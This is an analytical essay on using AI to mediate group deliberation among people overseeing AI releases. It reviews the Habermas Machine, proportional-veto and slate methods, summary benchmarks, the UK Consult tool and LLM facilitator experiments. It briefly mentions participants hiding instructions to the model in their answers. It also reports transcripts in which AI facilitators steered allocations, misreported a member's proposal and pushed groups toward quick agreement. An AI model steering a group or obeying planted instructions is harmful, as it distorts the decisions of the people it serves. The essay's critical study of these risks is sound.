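Ranking is fair if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. The model may be less accurate for people who explain themselves badly or whose views are rare in the training data. The 2026 paper suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a member for more detail when a prediction is uncertain. It also suggests counting methods that account for this uncertainty, which would help with the coin-toss problem.

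A simpler remedy is for the nine reviewers to rank all the drafts themselves. Sixty-four drafts of 126 words each come to about 8,000 words, or half an hour's reading. Comparing that many takes longer, but a group making an important release decision can spare the time. Predicted votes are necessary only when there are far more drafts or when people will not read them.

Even accurate predictions depend on members writing what they really think. Someone who learns how the system responds could write a misleading opinion to get a result they prefer. Participants in the experiments had little reason to do this, but an employee who wants a launch to go ahead has an obvious one.

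Aggregation is the easiest part to change, because replacing the rule doesn't require retraining a model. Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze rule is the wrong choice for finding common ground because it favours majorities. If five of nine members rank a statement first, it wins, even when the other four rank it last out of 16.

They prefer a standard called the proportional veto core, which gives every coalition a power to block in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives:

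share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − share of members in the coalition

With nine members and 16 statements, the numbers are:

| Members in the coalition | Alternatives they must all prefer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 8 |

A single member can always block the statement they rank last, and larger coalitions can block more. To find a statement that none of them can block, one can choose a member at random, delete that member's least favourite draft, and repeat until one draft remains. In tests on preferences that ChatGPT simulated, the Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that were far from meeting this standard.

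The same paper questions the Schulze rule's protection against clones. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Even a small minority can block it under the veto standard, since the neutral statements make up 99% of the alternatives. The protection may also fail when statements are similar but not identical in everyone's rankings.

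Like bridging, a veto in AI oversight suits shared rules better than warnings, because people who dislike a warning can help remove it.

### Whether endorsement amounts to deliberation

Several critics accept the experimental results but deny that they show deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine reduces people to producing opinions and rating texts. Participants contribute four times, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. On this account, deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should want, but the machine takes their wants as given and looks for the text that satisfies most of them.

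The critics also think the machine misrepresents Habermas. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas holds that a genuine argument requires people to be open to agreement but can succeed without reaching it. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) also raises doubts about the nature of the agreement the machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe's position is that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reaching their own conclusions.

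Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. The 2026 paper gives the example of a statement that the group agrees on one point but disagrees on another. The outputs are also non-binding proposals that people can reject.

The machine's ability to describe a disagreement answers only part of the objection, because the procedure always names a winning statement, even if every draft is poor. Organisers could fix this by setting a minimum level of endorsement and, if no statement reaches it, reporting that the group did not agree. Members already rate how strongly they endorse each finalist, so they would have no extra work. For people who oversee an AI model, learning that they can't agree may be the most useful result, since they then know that the evidence or the criteria need more attention.

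Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers chose the questions. The team wrote 175 examples, used a language model to generate 10,000 more from them, and then removed some, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. The examples included the question of whether horoscopes are good for people, and Palomo Hernández notes the absence of questions about regulating large technology companies. Palomo Hernández concedes that the machine would work equally well on questions from its users. A company that used such a machine to consult overseers would have the same opportunity to avoid awkward questions.

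### Bland statements

People can endorse a statement because it says very little. "We should release the model with appropriate safeguards" would probably win all nine reviewers' approval without settling their disagreement about which safeguards are appropriate. A precise statement, such as one that rules out overnight jobs, is easier to oppose.

The original experiments are somewhat reassuring, since outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones. DeepMind had trained the system on ratings of quality as well as agreement. But the groups were small, and in the 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland texts.

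Overseers could test for blandness by giving a statement to people outside the group and asking which of several specific decisions it is consistent with. If it is consistent with all of them, the group has agreed on wording but still has to make the decision.

### Members who never meet

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that much of the value of deliberation lies in the friction between people. Disagreements and emotional reactions show participants what others care about, and dealing with them can build respect and trust. The experiments measured agreement with statements but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Sætra also worries that people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

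The 2026 paper accepts that private mediation may do little for trust and empathy, but notes that people who write in private can say what they think without worrying about how the others will react. In surveys after the discussions, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure to change their own. The paper also suggests that a human facilitator could edit statements drafted by the machine before showing them to the group.

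Both arguments apply to the reviewers. A junior employee may find it easier to criticise a launch privately than in a meeting with the executive who wants it. But in a discussion, a specialist who reads a colleague's report can ask how long the model took to break into the software, and the colleague can answer. With the Habermas Machine, the specialist has to ask in a critique, which the person who knows the answer may never see. A group could get most of both benefits by collecting opinions privately and letting everyone read and question them before asking the machine for drafts.

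### Use since 2024

Palomo Hernández observed in 2025 that DeepMind had not released the machine to the public and that only its designers had tested it. DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' responses, so outsiders can check the analysis, but repeating the experiments would require new groups of people.

Researchers have mostly tried to extend the idea. The veto rule and the method for fairer writing both start from weaknesses in the original design. *Habermolt* goes further by replacing the participants with AI representatives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post about that project, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, describes systems like the Habermas Machine as combining hundreds or thousands of opinions, but DeepMind's experiments involved only small groups.

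The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* reports on a pilot of DELiberationIO, a related Stanford platform that helps the government of Washington, DC, find out what residents want. The Habermas Machine's results may not hold for such platforms, which may work quite differently. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation.

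Recruitment may also be harder outside an experiment. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which researchers told people about AI-assisted deliberation and asked whether they would take part. The AI assistance made people less willing, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. DeepMind's participants had agreed to join a paid study, so its results are weak evidence about people who would refuse. On a panel that oversees an AI model, sceptics are among the people most likely to look for faults, so a mediator that deterred them would weaken the panel.

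## Summaries of thousands of opinions, and who gets left out

Summarising is the simplest job for a mediator because a summary only has to report what people said, whereas a group statement has to win their endorsement. When a thousand testers comment on a new model, the people who decide on its release will probably read a summary rather than the comments, so they will not see what the summary left out.

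*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well language models do this job. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions, for their views on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions, producing 750 summaries, and 4,500 other people rated them. Each rater first wrote an opinion on the question, then scored a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

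- Representativeness: how well the summary reflects the rater's own view.
- Informativeness: how much useful information it gives.
- Neutrality: how balanced it is.
- Policy approval: whether the rater would accept policymakers using it to make decisions.

The researchers then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it estimates the four scores that person would give. On ratings held back from training, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's scores, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The correlation for representativeness was 0.50, so the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. The judge is therefore useful for averages over hundreds of opinions, but it can't establish whether a summary represents a particular person.

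Eighteen models then summarised samples of 10 to 300 opinions, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion in its sample. The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, but ratings of 1 to 5 correspond to scores of 0.25 to 0.75, so one point on the raters' scale equals 0.125. GPT-5-Mini came first with an average of 0.622, or about 4 out of 5. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came last with 0.550, or about 3.4.

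Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that models fail to use larger sets. But each score is an average over the people whose opinions were summarised, so the plateau also means that a summary of 300 opinions represented the average person as well as a summary of 100 did.

The order of the opinions made no consistent difference. In lists of 500 and 1,000, two models represented people near the end about as well as people near the start. (The paper's list of contributions mentions "order bias", but its own test found none.)

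### Two kinds of minority

The average participant can remain well represented even when a summary leaves out a few people's views. To check for this, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and how AI had changed people's lives. They counted participants as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented these people less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the raters' five-point scale.

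The researchers also looked for opinions that were unusual as texts, whatever their writers thought. A program turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar opinions got similar lists. The researchers grouped the opinions by position on tariffs, or by topic for the question about AI, and calculated a local outlier factor for each opinion x within its group:

LOF(x) = average density around the 20 nearest neighbours of x / density around x

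An opinion with many similar ones scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher. For opinions on tariffs, the researchers treated the highest-scoring tenth of each group as the minority.

Summaries represented these opinions less well too, by about 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the difference. The gap for these opinions averaged 0.036 across all ten original questions, or about 0.3 of a point.

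The two methods identified mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. One participant wrote that the tariffs would restart useful conversations about race, which hardly anyone else said, but did not feel in the minority. Another felt in the minority after writing that more data was needed, which was a common answer.

Some gap is reasonable, because a short summary should give more space to common views. Part of it may also come from the judge, which learned mainly from common opinions and may be worse at recognising an unusual one in a summary. That would produce a similar gap whichever model wrote the summary, and the gap was similar for all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040. The researchers could check this by asking people with unusual opinions to rate the summaries.

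All nine reviewers favoured release, so the one who found that nobody had tested the monitoring system on overnight jobs had no reason to feel in a minority. Asking people whether they felt overlooked would therefore miss this finding, but measuring how isolated each comment is from the others might catch it. A company could attach the full text of the 20 most isolated comments out of a thousand to the summary, which would add very little reading.

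### Sorting comments for the British government

Consult, a tool from the British government's AI team i.AI, sorts comments into themes instead of replacing them with a summary. Its first trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses to six open questions. According to BetaNews' *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses*, Consult proposed a list of themes for each question, Scottish officials checked and refined the list, and Consult then assigned the responses to the themes. Officials can open a theme and read the original responses in it.

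Experts also reviewed the responses by hand. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official account of the trial, Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that were right, with recall, the share of the right labels that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the experts and the tool each assigned 100 labels, a score of 0.76 would mean that 76 matched, so the tool added 24 labels that the experts rejected and missed 24 that they wanted. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that, according to i.AI, the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is good evidence about the main themes, but if only five people raised a theme, the tool could miss all five mentions without changing the ranking of the others.

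The government later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, which informed its decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240. Consult's labels matched those of human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams working by hand agreed with each other only 55% of the time. When people disagree this much, there is often no single right label. The comparison is fair only if the analysts chose their labels without seeing the tool's, because people are more likely to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently.

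Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, an average of 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. *Consult*, the public record of the tool from the technology department (DSIT), describes it as a first stage that frees analysts for deeper work. The benefit depends on whether analysts use that time to read the responses the tool has sorted.

A company could sort its testers' reports in the same way, but sorting by theme can separate facts that matter only when combined. Consult would probably have filed the reviewers' three findings under hacking, monitoring and launch plans. Someone who read one theme at a time would know no more than the reviewer who reported that finding.

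### A guaranteed place on the list

The writer of a summary, human or machine, decides how much space each view gets. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) replaces this discretion with a rule. Its method produces a short list of statements, called a slate, and every large enough group with a shared view is entitled to a place on it. The statements may contradict one another, so the method doesn't have to find one text that suits everyone, as the Habermas Machine has to. Fish, Gölz and colleagues prove that the method always satisfies the rule, provided that a language model answers two kinds of query correctly.

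Write u_i(α) for the rating that person i would give to statement α, from 0 ("not at all" my opinion) to 4 ("perfectly").

- A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns u_i(α). The model predicts the rating from what the person has written, so the person need not have seen the statement.
- A generative query, GEN(S, r), looks at a set of people S and returns the statement, out of all possible statements, whose r-th highest rating among them is greatest.

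The number r sets how many people the statement has to appeal to. With 100 people and r = 100, the model looks for the text that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, which tends to produce a statement that says only what everyone can accept. With r = 20, it looks for a text that 20 people like very much, whatever the other 80 think.

The rule is called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people share a slate of k statements. It must be possible to match each person i to a statement ω(i), with about n/k people per statement, so that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

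|S| ≥ n/k

u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S

u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

If a group is big enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate the same statement at θ or higher, then at least one of them must be matched to a statement they rate at θ or higher.

The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement that n/k of the remaining people would like best.
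2. Add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining people who rate it highest, match them to it, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate is full.

### Why 20 people in 100 get a statement

Suppose 100 testers must fit their advice about a new model into five statements. Each statement stands for 100/5 = 20 people. The testers hold three views and would rate statements of each as follows:

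| Testers | Improve monitoring | Ban overnight jobs | Delay the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In every round, at least one view still has 20 remaining supporters who rate it 4. The final slate has three statements about monitoring, perhaps differing in detail, one about banning overnight jobs and one about delay. A vote for a single statement would have selected only a monitoring statement.

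The balanced matching also prevents small groups from getting more than their share of the slate. A slate with one statement on monitoring, two on the ban and two on delay would include every view, but it would make monitoring look like a concern of one tester in five. Only 20 of the 60 testers who support monitoring could be matched to the statement on it. The other 40 would be matched to statements they rate 0 or 1, though there are enough of them to justify another statement on monitoring.

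The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate some statement at θ or more. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside, so their statement is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least θ. The statement the model chooses has a 20th-highest rating at least as high. The person set aside is among the 20 who rate the chosen statement highest, and therefore rates it at θ or more.

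This protects at least one member of the group, but not necessarily the other 19, who are now too few to make a claim. A small change in numbers can also matter a lot. If one supporter of delay switches to monitoring, the groups are 61, 20 and 19. After four rounds, one supporter of monitoring and 19 supporters of delay remain, and the last statement has to suit all 20. The monitoring supporter rates delay 0 and the other 19 rate monitoring 1, so the procedure picks a fourth statement on monitoring and leaves delay off the slate, unless the model can write a compromise that all 20 rate above 1.

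Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, make this cutoff less abrupt by limiting the slate's total length instead of the number of statements. If the limit is B words, a statement of c words needs about c × n/B supporters. With 100 testers and a 100-word limit, the 19 supporters of delay could claim up to 19 words, enough for the nine-word statement "Delay the launch until someone has tested overnight monitoring."

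If nine reviewers divide a 100-word summary equally, each gets about 11 words, enough for "The model can break into business software after many unbroken hours." In a panel of a thousand, each person gets a tenth of a word. Proportional representation protects groups, so a large panel needs another way to include a fact that only one person knows.

### The chatbot study

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues, funded by OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI, tried the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to each user. They selected 100 US residents to reflect the population by age, gender and race, and asked them to describe their views in their own words and rate six example statements. GPT-4 answered the queries.

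The researchers tested GPT-4's predictions by hiding one of each person's six ratings and asking the model to estimate it from the other five and the written answers. Over 600 such tests, the estimates were typically within one step of the real rating. GPT-4 avoided extreme estimates, which does no harm if it affects everyone equally, because the procedure depends only on the order of the ratings. But if GPT-4 avoided extremes more for some people than for others, those people's strong preferences would look weak.

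Generative queries were harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4 everyone's views in one prompt, the results changed with small changes in wording, barely responded to r, and were often bland for large groups. They therefore had GPT-4 write several candidates for different sets of people, including small clusters with similar opinions, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. Four of the five final statements came from these clusters. The proof requires each statement to be the best possible one, but nobody can confirm this because nobody can search all possible statements.

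GPT-4 also could not read 100 people's full answers at once, so the researchers shortened the answers. They prove that a random sample of people is enough if opinions have some structure, for example if they vary along a few dimensions. The sample size needed does not depend on the size of the population. It is on the order of k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where d measures how complex the opinions are and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Reading limits matter less now, and the summarisers in the 2025 benchmark read 1,000 opinions at a time.

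Four of the five statements called for privacy, data security or user control, and the fifth said chatbots must not give false or misleading information. The researchers showed the slate to another 100 US residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. Seventy-five said their statement captured their opinion perfectly, 18 said mostly, and seven said somewhat or less. Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were matched to.

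Four of the five statements are about privacy, security or user control, roughly in proportion to the 72 of the original 100 participants who had raised those concerns. The repetition does leave less room for other concerns. Thirty-five participants had worried that a chatbot's information could cause direct harm, for instance by helping criminals, but no statement deals with criminal use. This omission breaks the rule only if at least 20 people would have rated a statement about criminal use above the ones they were matched to.

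The study did not test a simpler slate for comparison, which makes it less impressive that 93% felt mostly or perfectly represented. GPT-4 wrote one of the six example statements, that users should always be able to opt out of personalisation, without reading anybody's answers. Of the first 100 participants, 49 said that it captured their opinion perfectly. The two surveys prepared people differently, so 49 and 75 are not directly comparable. But since a statement based on nobody's input fully satisfied about half of those participants, it was probably easy to represent people's opinions on this question.

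The second survey also tested whether the slate suited the public, rather than the 100 people whose opinions went into it. These 100 people never saw the finished statements.

### When the possible statements are unlimited

A slate of statements doesn't help when overseers need one rule for a model. The proportional veto, which Chooi and colleagues prefer to the Habermas Machine's voting rule, lets a coalition block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. That share is easy to count when there are 16 drafts, but a language model can write an endless number. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure the share by how often the model would write the alternatives they prefer.

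Let μ(S) be the probability that the model's next statement belongs to a set S. A coalition T, out of n people, can block statement a if all its members prefer everything in S to a and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

The tolerance ε makes blocking harder. If ε is zero, 30 people out of 100 can block a statement only if they prefer more than 70% of what the model would write to it. With ε = 0.05, they must prefer more than 75%. Some tolerance is necessary because, with endless alternatives, there may always be another statement that everyone likes better. The critical ε of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it, so lower values mean better common ground.

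The procedure finds such a statement by sampling many from the model, then having randomly chosen people delete their least favourites until one is left. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε² and does not depend on how many people there are. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. Halving ε raises that to about 48,000.

Most of this effort goes into recognising a good statement rather than writing one. About 30 samples will include an acceptable statement with 95% probability, but identifying it can be like telling which way a slightly biased coin leans. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the 1/ε² growth in the worst case.

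No person can pick a least favourite from 10,800 texts. People could compare the texts in pairs, but the whole procedure would then take about 58 million comparisons, so a model would have to answer on their behalf. The experiments suggest that much smaller samples often work, though a model answered in place of people in those experiments too.

For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 voters with invented backgrounds. It wrote a statement for each voter and then ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. The researchers gave the methods they compared only 20 voters and 20 statements, and scored the results against the full set. On abortion, the most common first choice had an average critical ε of 0.0865, worse than a random statement at 0.0609. The Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses, averaged 0.0108, and a veto-based rule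 averaged 0.0008. The veto-based rule was clearly better, but the Schulze rule also did well on average, since a tolerance of about 1% is enough to protect its winner.

They also asked GPT to write a common-ground statement itself, with varying amounts of information. This worked well for a mixed population and badly for a group made up only of conservatives:

| Method, on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
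|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT reads 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT also sees the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT reads the voters' backgrounds but not the statements | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Abortion was the worst case; on healthcare, GPT given only the topic scored 0.0050 with conservative voters, far better than a random statement. Still, the results suggest that a model asked for common ground may write for the general public instead of the specific group it is meant to serve. A panel of security specialists also differs from the general public, so a company should let the panel's members choose among statements rather than accept the compromise the model proposes.

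The veto standard depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose 30 of 100 overseers rank unconditional release last. They can block it if one draft in ten proposes it, because they prefer the other 90% of drafts, but not if six in ten do, because they then prefer only 40%. Whoever chooses the model and the prompt therefore helps decide how much power a minority has. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution of drafts broadly acceptable, and suggest having the model write each draft from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter.

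### When the model answers wrongly

Each of these guarantees assumes that the queries get accurate answers. Boehmer and colleagues acknowledge that the original guarantee for slates fails when the answers are inaccurate. Their version allows predicted ratings to be off by a certain amount and generated statements to fall short of the best possible, but a group must be larger, or prefer its own statement by a wider margin, before the guarantee protects it. The procedure can be run without knowing how large the errors are, but the strength of the protection is then unknown too.

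For single statements, the method depends on predicting people's preferences correctly. If a model deletes the wrong "least favourite" on someone's behalf, that person loses their veto. The sampled statements themselves cannot be wrong answers, because whatever the model writes defines the veto standard.

Errors are most dangerous when they all affect the same people. In the example of the 100 testers, suppose the model wrongly predicts that the 20 who want a delay would rate improved monitoring at 4 and a delay at only 3. The procedure then writes four statements on monitoring and one on banning overnight jobs. According to the predicted ratings, everyone is perfectly represented, but the 20 testers who want a delay are represented by a statement they would actually rate 1.

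People can also cause errors deliberately. Fish and colleagues warn that they did not protect their system against participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers. A tester who wants a launch to go ahead has a reason to do this.

They suggest adding stages in which people vote or propose statements themselves. For a slate of five, the quickest such check is to ask all 100 testers to rate the finished statements, which takes each of them a few minutes. The 20 who want a delay would give low ratings, and the company would learn that the predictions were wrong before acting on them.

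## AI facilitators in live group decisions

An AI facilitator joins a live conversation, where it can ask questions, sum up what people have said and suggest that they are ready to decide. People who used the Habermas Machine, by contrast, never spoke to one another. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested such facilitators at Google DeepMind on a decision about how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The facilitators did not measurably bring groups closer to agreement, but they may have changed where some of the money went.

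### Dividing the money

Participants worked in groups of three over text chat. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of the nine charities, whose causes ranged from eye care in India to ocean pollution. Each member privately divided a budget among the three, the group talked for five minutes, and then each member divided the budget again. The average of the three final splits became the group's allocation. Each group had a different kind of facilitation in each round, in random order.

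Study 1, with 204 people, compared three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had a one-sentence instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared three conditions:

- No facilitator.
- A summarising facilitator, which restated views and pointed out where they overlapped or conflicted. Its instructions told it not to suggest figures.
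- A principles facilitator, which watched for six problems, such as agreement without reasons or a member who stayed quiet, and had a set remedy for each, usually a question.

All three were fast, inexpensive models from 2025, so current models might facilitate better.

### Measuring consensus

The consensus score uses Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between people who rate the same things. Three members and three charities give nine figures, and alpha compares two averages calculated from them:

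α = 1 − (average squared difference between members on the same charity) / (average squared difference between any two of the nine figures)

Parisi and colleagues converted alpha to a scale from 0 to 100. A group scores 100 if its members agree perfectly, and 25 if their figures for the same charity differ, on average, as much as any two of the nine figures do.

In one discussion, the three members' opening splits between oceans, orphans and rainforests were 50/25/25, 30/30/40 and 25/45/30, which together score about 2. In the last few seconds, one member proposed 45/30/25. If all three then entered that split, they scored 100.

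The measure can give a low score to members who nearly agree if the group has no favourite. Three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by at most one point on any charity, yet they score 0, because the three figures for each charity vary more than all nine figures do together. A facilitator could therefore raise a group's score by encouraging an uneven split, without bringing the members closer together. Simpler measures, such as the distance between members' splits, also showed little difference between the conditions in Study 2.

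Participants knew that groups with higher consensus would have more influence on the final division of the $7,200. This gave them a reason to take agreement seriously, but also to give way on a charity they cared about. A company that rewarded its reviewers for quick unanimity would create the same pressure.

### Little change in agreement, but a preference for facilitation

These are the averages from Study 2:

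| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly. The average gain was smaller with the principles facilitator than with none, although the paper describes the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. Consensus also had little room to improve, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement.

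Participants nevertheless preferred facilitation when they compared the three rounds. The preference was statistically significant, but two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people choosing at random would have picked a facilitated round two-thirds of the time. People who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). Overseers usually care about the outcome, so they may welcome a facilitator more than the average participant did.

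In Study 1, participants preferred the models that wrote more. GPT-5 mini wrote about 579 words per discussion, almost six times as many as the three members together, while Gemini wrote 539 and Haiku 226. But consensus rose by 27.9 points with Haiku, 26.2 with Gemini and only 17.3 with GPT-5 mini, so a company that chose its facilitator by user ratings could easily pick one that builds less consensus.

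### Which charities gained and lost

Parisi and colleagues also compared the average final allocation to each charity with and without a facilitator, because a consensus score doesn't show where a group's money went. Three members who all choose 50/50/0 score 100, and so do three who all choose 40/40/20.

The clearest difference was in the Global Fund for Women's average share, which was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. Together, the two shifts cost the charity roughly $65 of the $6,281 that Study 2 distributed, ignoring the extra weight for groups with high consensus.

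The other charity the paper singles out is the International Fund for Animal Welfare, which received more with Gemini as the facilitator in Study 1. This evidence is weaker because Study 1 had no groups without a facilitator, so the baseline came from Study 2, which had different participants.

Parisi and colleagues describe no correction for multiple tests in this analysis. Their paper uses stricter significance levels only to calculate how many groups they needed for the consensus comparison. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons in Study 2, and at the usual 5% level about one would look significant by chance. However, both results for the Global Fund for Women would pass a simple correction for 18 tests, since their p-values were below 0.001 and the corrected threshold would be 0.0028.

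The comparison has other weaknesses. Both shifts use the same baseline, the groups without a facilitator, so if those groups happened to favour the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would seem to have reduced its share. The comparison uses final allocations, not changes from where members started. If the test counted each member separately, it overstated the certainty of the result, because members of a group were trying to agree.

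Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had not designed the study to test for this effect. The result is a good reason to run a new experiment that names the charity and the direction of the shift in advance. For now, it makes it plausible that a facilitator can change what a group decides without changing the group's consensus score. It doesn't show that AI facilitators generally disfavour women's charities, or that 5.5 points is a typical shift. That figure is likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of 18 differences, and measuring small shifts reliably would require a much bigger study.

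### How a facilitator without a favourite can shift the result

No facilitator was told to favour a particular charity, but those in Study 1 were told to reach an exact split, which gives an advantage to any proposal that is already exact. Transcripts in the paper show how this can happen.

In a discussion facilitated by GPT-5 mini, the facilitator offered three ready-made splits when the only message so far was one member's "hi". It labelled one as equal, one as answering urgent need, and one as serving prevention and the long term. One member's first substantive message was just "option b", the split for urgent need, so both the figures and the reason for them came from the facilitator.

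The same facilitator later misread a member's request for a 40-40-20 split. The member explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator counted 40 for it. Its final proposal therefore gave the rainforest charity 21%, when the correct average was 14%, and took the difference from aid to Sudan. This unintended shift was bigger than either of those in Study 2. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could object.

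A facilitator's summary can also favour one proposal. In a group with Claude, one member wanted to give 70% to housing for orphans. Another proposed 40%, with 30% for each of the other two charities, and a third member agreed with the second. The facilitator then presented the 40/30/30 split as the group's current position, and mentioned the 70% proposal only when asking the first member to confirm the move away from it. The first member replied "Lol yes".

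In the third transcript, Gemini, the facilitator, pressed the group to reach a decision. The group was deciding on a split between two animal charities and housing for orphans. One member initially favored 40/40/20, and another favored 50/50/0 but offered to change. When the first member said 50/50/0 would also be fine, Gemini proposed it to the group. It asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "symbolic" share for orphans, then asked the remaining members by name to confirm. Less than three minutes into the discussion, it announced a unanimous decision. The group spent the remaining time, more than two minutes, congratulating itself.

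Each group might have reached the same result without the facilitator. In the last two examples, the members had already begun to converge before it stepped in. The transcripts show how a facilitator could steer a group, but they can't establish how often this happens.

Parisi and colleagues think facilitators shift allocations mainly by repeating members' proposals, which makes an unusual one look like a serious option. This explanation fits the summarising facilitator better than the principles facilitator, which mostly asked questions and was associated with the larger shift. Asking for reasons could change a decision legitimately. If a member cut a charity's share because a question exposed a weak argument, the change came from that member's own reasons. To distinguish this from steering, researchers would have to examine why members changed their allocations as well as how much.

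Human facilitators can influence groups too. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) found that moderators in a real group decision significantly changed participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing views in a limited way. Parisi and colleagues did not compare AI with human facilitators, so we can't tell from their study whether AI is worse. But it is harder for participants to discount a moderator who seems only to be repeating what the group said than one who openly takes a side.

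### Felt and measured inclusion

Counting both facilitators together, the most common reason participants gave for preferring one was that it had included everyone. Ninety gave this reason for the summarising facilitator and 106 for the principles one. Clear recaps were a more common reason for preferring the summarising facilitator, as were good questions for the principles one.

The transcripts show no such improvement. Members' message counts were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and members wrote slightly fewer messages. The principles facilitator recorded uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quiet members to speak in 251 of those cases, but this did not noticeably even out the discussion.

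Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The name is a little too strong, because people did not report feeling more included when asked directly. Right after each round, they rated how heard they had felt, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. They mentioned inclusion later, when explaining which round they had preferred. They may have been describing what the facilitator appeared to do, such as thanking people by name, rather than what it had done for them.

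The paper also says that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators steered. This would be worrying, but the paper gives no figures for trust, and the published questionnaire has no question about it. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people preferred facilitation in a study where it may also have shifted allocations.

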